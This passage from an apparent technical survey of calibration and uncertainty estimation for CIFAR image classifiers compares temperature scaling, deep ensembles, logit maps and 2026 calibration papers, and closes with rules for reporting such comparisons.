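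Averaging over several runs slowly reduces the uncertainty. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.005, the difference between their three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.004, so three runs are too few to establish a gap much smaller than 0.008. Corrections applied to the same trained networks are easier to compare, because researchers can calculate the difference on each network, which removes most of the variation between runs.

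Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, show how a single run can mislead. In the vision transformers they studied, each layer mixes the outputs of earlier layers with weights that depend on the image. Evenly spread weights might indicate an unreliable prediction, so they tested whether the spread separates right from wrong answers among images with similar confidence. One network on CIFAR-10 gave a p-value of 0.038, but two more trained the same way from other seeds gave 0.477 and 0.699. Liang and colleagues ran 30 such tests, and chance alone would produce 1.5 results below 0.05 on average.

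They also fitted two recalibration functions on 5,000 test images, one using the confidence alone and one using the confidence plus the spread of the weights, and compared them on the other 5,000. They split the images into three groups by that spread and recorded the ECE of the worst group. Across 24 networks, adding the spread changed this ECE by between −0.93 and +0.99 points, with an average of +0.04, and lowered it in 12. An experiment on one network could therefore have shown a gain or a loss of nearly a full point. The effect on NLL was clearer, with an average rise of 0.0084 and a 95% interval of 0.0061 to 0.0109, so adding the spread made the probabilities slightly worse.

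A comparison can find no gain even when one exists. Liang and colleagues planted a signal worth 0.010 of binary log loss in simulated labels, and one of their predictors recovered only 24% to 59% of it.

### Negative log-likelihood at the best temperature

Ashukha and colleagues propose comparing log-likelihoods only at each method's best temperature. They call this the calibrated log-likelihood, and its negative is the NLL after temperature scaling. The temperature that training produces can be far from the best one and is very easy to correct, so it should not determine which method ranks best.

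Their clearest example comes from ImageNet. Test-time augmentation averages a network's predictions over randomly cropped and mirrored copies of a test image. It raised the accuracy of deep ensembles but worsened their raw log-likelihood. At the best temperature, however, their log-likelihood was better with augmentation than without. In the label smoothing comparison on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling also reversed the ranking of the smoothed and ordinary Wide ResNets.

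Networks trained without the 5,000 images held out for the temperature are not directly comparable with published ones trained on all 50,000. Fitting on part of the test set avoids this but leaves fewer images for the measurement, so the result varies more. Ashukha and colleagues reduce the variation with test-time cross-validation:

1. Split the 10,000 test images at random into two halves.
2. Fit the temperature on one half and compute the metrics on the other.
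3. Swap the halves and do the same again.
4. Repeat with four more random splits and average the results.

The temperature used to score each image is fitted without that image. Repeating the split removes the dependence on one particular split, but sampling error remains because the test set has only 10,000 images. The procedure suits temperature scaling better than corrections with many parameters, since 5,000 labels are enough to fit one parameter but too few for matrix scaling on CIFAR-100.

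An ensemble has no single set of logits, but the logarithms of its averaged probabilities can serve as logits, because softmax turns them back into the same probabilities. Dividing these logarithms by T then works as it does for one network.

Berta and colleagues use the NLL after temperature scaling to estimate refinement, so comparing methods at their best temperatures is mostly a comparison of refinement. Methods with a lower NLL after temperature scaling also usually make fewer errors. Across the ensembles that Ashukha and colleagues tested, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86, and at the best temperature it was above 0.95. One exception is fast geometric ensembling, which collects several networks from short learning-rate cycles near a trained one. With ten ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10, its error was 4.73%, no better than the 4.69% of a single network,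 but its NLL was 0.137, compared with 0.150 for the single network.

Before temperature scaling, the approximate Bayesian methods had clearly better log-likelihoods than ordinary networks, but most of this advantage disappeared when the methods were compared at their best temperatures. A single ordinary network then matched variational inference, K-FAC Laplace and dropout sampling in most cases on two ResNets and a Wide ResNet. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, variational inference still had a lower NLL than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 (0.184 against 0.223). SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights along the training path and samples from it, also had a lower NLL on the Wide ResNet (0.105 against 0.125).

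### Why averaging lowers NLL and Brier score

Suppose two networks give the true class of an image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. An ensemble that averages the two probabilities gives the true class 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. Because the curve of −ln r bends upwards, the loss of an average probability is never larger than the average of the losses. This holds for every image and any number of networks, and the two are equal only when all the networks give the true class the same probability. An ensemble can still have a higher loss than its best member, as in this example.

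The Brier score behaves in the same way. The ensemble's score equals the average score of its members minus the average squared distance between each member's probabilities and the ensemble's. With two classes, the networks in the example have Brier scores of 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. Each network's probabilities are at a squared distance of 0.32 from the ensemble's, so the ensemble's score is 0.82 − 0.32 = 0.50. The gain from ensembling depends only on how much the networks disagree.

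ECE has no such guarantee, because averaging makes predictions less extreme. Suppose two networks classify pictures as cat or dog, each from its own clue. Each clue is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. If each network always gives its answer a confidence of 0.8, both are perfectly calibrated.

| Networks | Share of images | Averaged confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 68% | 0.80 | 94.1% |
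| Disagree | 32% | 0.50 | 50% |

When both networks agree, the ensemble is right 94.1% of the time, but its confidence is 0.80. Its ECE is therefore 0.096, while each member's ECE is 0. The ensemble's NLL is still lower, at 0.429 against 0.500 for each member. A temperature of 0.5 raises its confidence to 0.941 when the networks agree and leaves it at 0.50 when they disagree, which reduces the ECE to 0 and the NLL to 0.374.

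Ordinary CIFAR networks are overconfident, so averaging their predictions usually improves calibration. The deep ensemble of ResNet-18 networks mentioned earlier had an ECE of 0.8%, against 3.5% for a single network. Researchers should fit the temperature after averaging, because calibrating each member first may make the average underconfident. Ashukha and colleagues found that ensembles are generally better calibrated than single networks but still benefit from temperature scaling.

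### The deep ensemble equivalent

An NLL improvement of 0.01 is hard to interpret without knowing the network and the dataset. Ashukha and colleagues therefore express each method's result as the size of the deep ensemble that would match it. This deep ensemble equivalent is the smallest number of independently trained networks whose averaged predictions have a calibrated log-likelihood at least as good as the method's, with linear interpolation between whole numbers. For this comparison, they trained 128 networks for each of four architectures on each CIFAR dataset, 1,024 in all.

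The table gives the equivalents when each method averages 100 predictions per image. Snapshot ensembles raise and lower the learning rate in cycles and save the network at the end of each cycle. Cyclical SGLD also cycles the learning rate, but it adds noise to the training steps and saves three networks per cycle.

| Method | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
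| Snapshot ensembles | 33.8 | 100 | 26.8 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 10.5 | 4.1 | 28.2 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| K-FAC Laplace | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Dropout sampling | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

An average of a hundred dropout samples performed about as well as a single network. Samples from dropout, K-FAC Laplace and variational inference are all close to a single trained network, so their predictions differ little and averaging them reduces the loss only slightly. The cyclical methods sample from different regions of weight space, and averaging reduces their loss more.

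The scale cannot fall below 1, so a method that harms the network gets the same score as one that does nothing. It is also imprecise for large ensembles, because adding the hundredth network hardly changes the NLL. On the Wide ResNet, an actual ensemble of 100 networks scored 86. Snapshot ensembles reached 100 there with about 70 networks, and Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the members of their deep ensemble needed longer training.

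The deep ensemble equivalent measures quality for a given number of test predictions, so considering training compute can lead to a different choice of method. On average, deep ensembles needed two to five times as many epochs on CIFAR to reach the same quality as methods that save several networks from one training run. But those methods had to store and run many more networks, so prediction took up to 25 times as much compute.

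Test-time augmentation needs no extra training and is a strong baseline. On CIFAR-10, using ten randomly augmented copies of each image lowered the NLL of a single VGG-16 from 0.223 to 0.174. With the same augmentation, dropout sampling had an NLL of 0.177 and variational inference 0.169, so most of their advantage over the single network disappeared. Augmentation did not help the strongest methods, and the NLL of ten Wide ResNets rose slightly, from 0.095 to 0.098.

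### Corrupted images

In an influential early comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-20 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted versions of the test images. They used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. Their ensembles had ten networks, and dropout sampling averaged 128 predictions. For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperature on clean images.

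The table gives the median over all the corrupted test sets. For ECE, it also gives the upper quartile, which the worst quarter of the test sets exceeded.

| Method | Brier score | NLL | ECE | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 1.120 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.871 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.823 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
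| Dropout sampling | 0.349 | 0.771 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.653 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Ensembles had the best median Brier score and NLL, while dropout sampling had the lowest median ECE. The ECE difference of 0.3 points is weak evidence for dropout because it is less than one standard error of the accuracy on a single test set of 10,000 images. On the harder corruptions, the ensembles also had a clearly lower ECE. On the mildest quarter of corruptions, they were worse than temperature scaling, with a lower quartile of 0.031 against 0.022.

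(The Brier formula in Ovadia and colleagues' paper divides by the number of classes, but on CIFAR-10 that form cannot exceed 0.2, so the published values must be sums over the classes.)

Temperature scaling fitted on clean images kept the ECE low under mild corruption, but the ECE rose steeply as corruption increased. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network to test whether an ensemble does better only because it has more weights. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five networks.

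The comparison did not set every method to its best temperature, which the rule of Ashukha and colleagues would require. This is reasonable for corrupted images, because nobody can fit a temperature to an unseen kind of corruption. The comparison therefore shows how well each method performs without adjustment, and some of the ensembles' lead may come from softer probabilities.

### A benchmark of 117,702 networks

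In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) examined whether calibration metrics rank networks in the same order. They used trained networks from NATS-Bench, a public collection for research on automatic network design that covers 6,466 ways of connecting the layers and 32,768 combinations of layer widths. With each design trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, this makes 117,702 networks. They computed 102 measurements for these networks, 90 of which were binned, with between 5 and 500 bins. They fitted temperatures on 20% of each test set and tested on the other 80%.

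Most of the metrics ranked the networks similarly before temperature scaling. ECE agreed with equal-mass ECE, NLL, the Brier score and two measures that need no bins. Classwise ECE agreed less, and its equal-mass version ranked the networks on the reduced ImageNet in partly the opposite order to the usual metrics.

This agreement supports ECE less than it appears to, because the collection contains both good and bad networks, and any sensible metric can distinguish a severely overconfident network from a well-calibrated one. Researchers comparing ten good methods need a metric that can detect much smaller differences. In experiments by Nixon and colleagues, changing the variant of ECE changed the ranking of eight correction methods.

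On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between a network's ECE before and after temperature scaling was almost zero, so ECE before scaling hardly predicts which network will be best calibrated afterwards. After scaling, ECE also depended more on the number of bins. Compared with 15 bins, it roughly doubled with 100 and quintupled with 500, and the rankings with 100 and 500 bins were barely related. The noise floor grows with the square root of the number of bins, so it would rise by similar factors, 2.6 and 5.8. Much of the ECE after scaling could therefore be chance, which would also explain the near-zero correlation.

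Tao and colleagues found that the architectures with the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 generally did not have the lowest ECE on CIFAR-100, so a method that is well calibrated on one dataset needs a new test on the other. Among CIFAR-10 networks with more than 90% accuracy, the more accurate ones had lower ECEs, but this pattern disappeared when the comparison included the less accurate networks.

### Logit maps in 2026

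The most recent post-hoc methods replace the single temperature with a logit map, which passes every logit through the same increasing function. The map can stretch some parts of the scale more than others without changing the predicted class. InvLT, from Zhao and colleagues, learns this function with a small network and trains a second network to invert it, which pushes the function towards being increasing. An older method, DIAG, computes the function by numerically integrating a positive slope.

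Zhan and Shen let the function vary from image to image, because a network's overconfidence can differ between images with the same top logit. They split the CIFAR-100 test images with a top logit between 10 and 11 into two halves by the gap between the two largest probabilities. The uncorrected networks were overconfident by 18.1 points on the half with the smaller gap and by 4.3 points on the half with the larger gap. A single curve treats a logit of 10.5 the same way in both halves. Their map also takes the two largest probabilities as input, so it can correct the halves differently.

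They fitted 13 corrections, including their own, on 5,000 held-out images for each of ten ResNet-50 networks. The table shows some of the averages, with ECE computed using ten equal-width bins.

| Correction | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.209 | 3.13% | 0.976 | 11.77% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.166 | 0.96% | 0.876 | 4.44% |
| Histogram binning | 0.350 | 0.86% | 2.179 | 6.53% |
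| Matrix scaling | 0.158 | 0.91% | 0.825 | 3.81% |
| DIAG | 0.158 | 0.75% | 0.792 | 3.76% |
| InvLT | 0.156 | 0.69% | 0.790 | 3.43% |
| Zhan and Shen's map | 0.155 | 0.60% | 0.778 | 1.89% |

On CIFAR-10, histogram binning has a lower ECE than temperature scaling, but its NLL is worse than even the uncorrected network's. It assigns a probability of zero or close to it in bins with no positive cases, so an unexpected label there raises NLL sharply. The best method is different again under classwise ECE, where matrix scaling (0.288%) and two other corrections that treat classes separately did slightly better than Zhan and Shen's map (0.301%).

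The logit maps clearly improve on temperature scaling on CIFAR-100. Zhan and Shen's map lowers NLL by 0.098, about ten times the standard deviation between seeds. All the corrections start from the same networks. On CIFAR-10, NLL falls by 0.011 and ECE falls from 0.96% to 0.60%, but these ECE values are close to the noise floor, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for each method.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with five ResNet-50 networks. Both papers report an NLL of 0.79 for InvLT on CIFAR-100, but its ECE is 1.67% in Zhao and colleagues' paper and 3.43% in Zhan and Shen's. The papers used different numbers of bins (15 and 10, respectively), but that cannot fully explain the gap, because a kernel estimate of ECE, which uses no bins, also differs (1.90% and 3.48%). The gap may be partly due to Zhao and colleagues choosing the settings with the lowest test ECE.

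In their results, Dirichlet calibration with settings chosen by ECE has an ECE of 1.96% on CIFAR-100, close to the best in the table, but its NLL of 0.98 is no better than that of the uncorrected network. Zhan and Shen report an ECE of 3.83% and an NLL of 0.830 for the same method. Choosing settings by ECE can thus select a version with poor probabilities.

One bad run also distorts the temperature scaling baseline in Zhao and colleagues' paper. Its average ECE on CIFAR-100 is 4.67%, with a standard deviation of 4.08 points over the five networks, a spread they attribute to one poor fit. If the other four networks had similar ECEs, those were a little under 3% and the fifth was about 12% or 13%, roughly the error of an uncorrected network. Most of the gap between temperature scaling and InvLT would then come from that one fit.

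### Other comparisons from 2026

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare training methods in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*. Their own, EUA-Cal, freezes a copy of the network at an early epoch, when it is still well calibrated, and penalises the final network for moving away from the copy's predictions. The table shows four of the existing methods they tested with ResNet-50, including CRL, the ranking loss that Zhu and colleagues also tested.

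| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.57% | 3.36% | 76.75% | 9.19% |
| Label smoothing | 94.78% | 3.74% | 76.77% | 3.96% |
| Focal loss | 94.40% | 1.81% | 75.88% | 1.77% |
| CRL | 93.94% | 0.86% | 76.87% | 5.81% |

Of the four methods, CRL has the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 and focal loss has the lowest on CIFAR-100. CRL also makes 63 more errors than ordinary training on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ECE and accuracy alone are not enough to judge whether the better calibration is worth those errors, and Xie and colleagues did not use a proper score for image classification. They average each method's ranks on ECE, equal-mass ECE and accuracy, which gives calibration twice the weight of accuracy. They do not compare against temperature scaling, which would probably remove most of the ECE of the ordinary networks.

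In VOLTA, Ray and Srivastava compare ten methods with their own, which classifies an image by its distance to a learned prototype of each class and then applies temperature scaling. They trained with three random seeds. VOLTA has an ECE of 0.010 on CIFAR-10, against 0.044 to 0.102 for the other methods. Those methods include temperature scaling, and its ECE of at least 0.044 is surprising because Guo and colleagues reached ECEs below 0.01 with it on five CIFAR-10 networks. The temperature scaling baseline may have been badly fitted.

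VOLTA's accuracy is at most 86.4%, far below the 94% to 95% of an ordinary ResNet-18. Its Brier score of 0.175 is more than twice the 0.074 that Berta and colleagues measured for a temperature-scaled ResNet-18. VOLTA's low ECE therefore does not make its probabilities better than those of a well-trained standard network. The paper is also unclear about whether its baselines included ensembles. The abstract lists "ensemble methods" among the ten, but the list of contributions names Posterior Networks, a different kind of method, in their place.

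### Whether anything beats temperature scaling and ensembles

Logit maps achieve lower NLL than temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 in both papers that tested them. On CIFAR-10 the improvement is small, and ECE cannot measure it reliably.

Deep ensembles improve NLL more than logit maps do. Ashukha and colleagues found that ten Wide ResNets at the best temperature had an NLL of 0.095 on CIFAR-10, 24% below a single network, and 0.595 on CIFAR-100, 25% below. Zhan and Shen's map lowered NLL by 7% and 11% relative to temperature scaling. The papers used different networks, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. The papers on logit maps did not test ensembles, and in the results here, no method that needs less compute consistently matched ten independent networks. Snapshot ensembles came closest, but their advantage varied widely with the architecture.

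The two approaches can be combined, since a logit map can also correct an ensemble's averaged probabilities. An ensemble of ten requires ten training runs and ten predictions per image, while a logit map takes seconds or minutes to fit. A comparison should therefore report these computing requirements next to the scores.

### What a comparison should report

Readers can interpret a comparison of uncertainty methods on CIFAR if its authors follow a few rules:

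- Give the accuracy of every method next to its other scores, since NLL and the Brier score both depend on it.
- State whether NLL is an average over images in natural logarithms, and whether the Brier score is a sum over the classes or divided by their number.
- Name the ECE estimator and give the number and type of bins, together with the noise floor for the network in question.
- Say what AUC means. For misclassification detection, name the score and add AURC or AUGRC, because the AUROCs of models with different errors are not comparable. For out-of-distribution detection, name the foreign datasets and report each one separately.
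- Train each method with several seeds and give the spread. Say whether the seeds change the trained network or only the images that the correction was fitted on.
- Report all the metrics before and after temperature scaling, with the fitted temperature and the images used to fit it.
- Describe how the settings of every method were chosen, including the baselines, and never choose them by test results.
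- Give the number of networks and the number of predictions per image.

For temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, Zhan and Shen report the accuracy, the NLL and ECE before and after scaling, the number and type of bins, and the spread over ten seeds. They do not report a Brier score, which would measure how well the probabilities fit the whole label vector, or an AUGRC, which would measure how well low confidence identifies errors.
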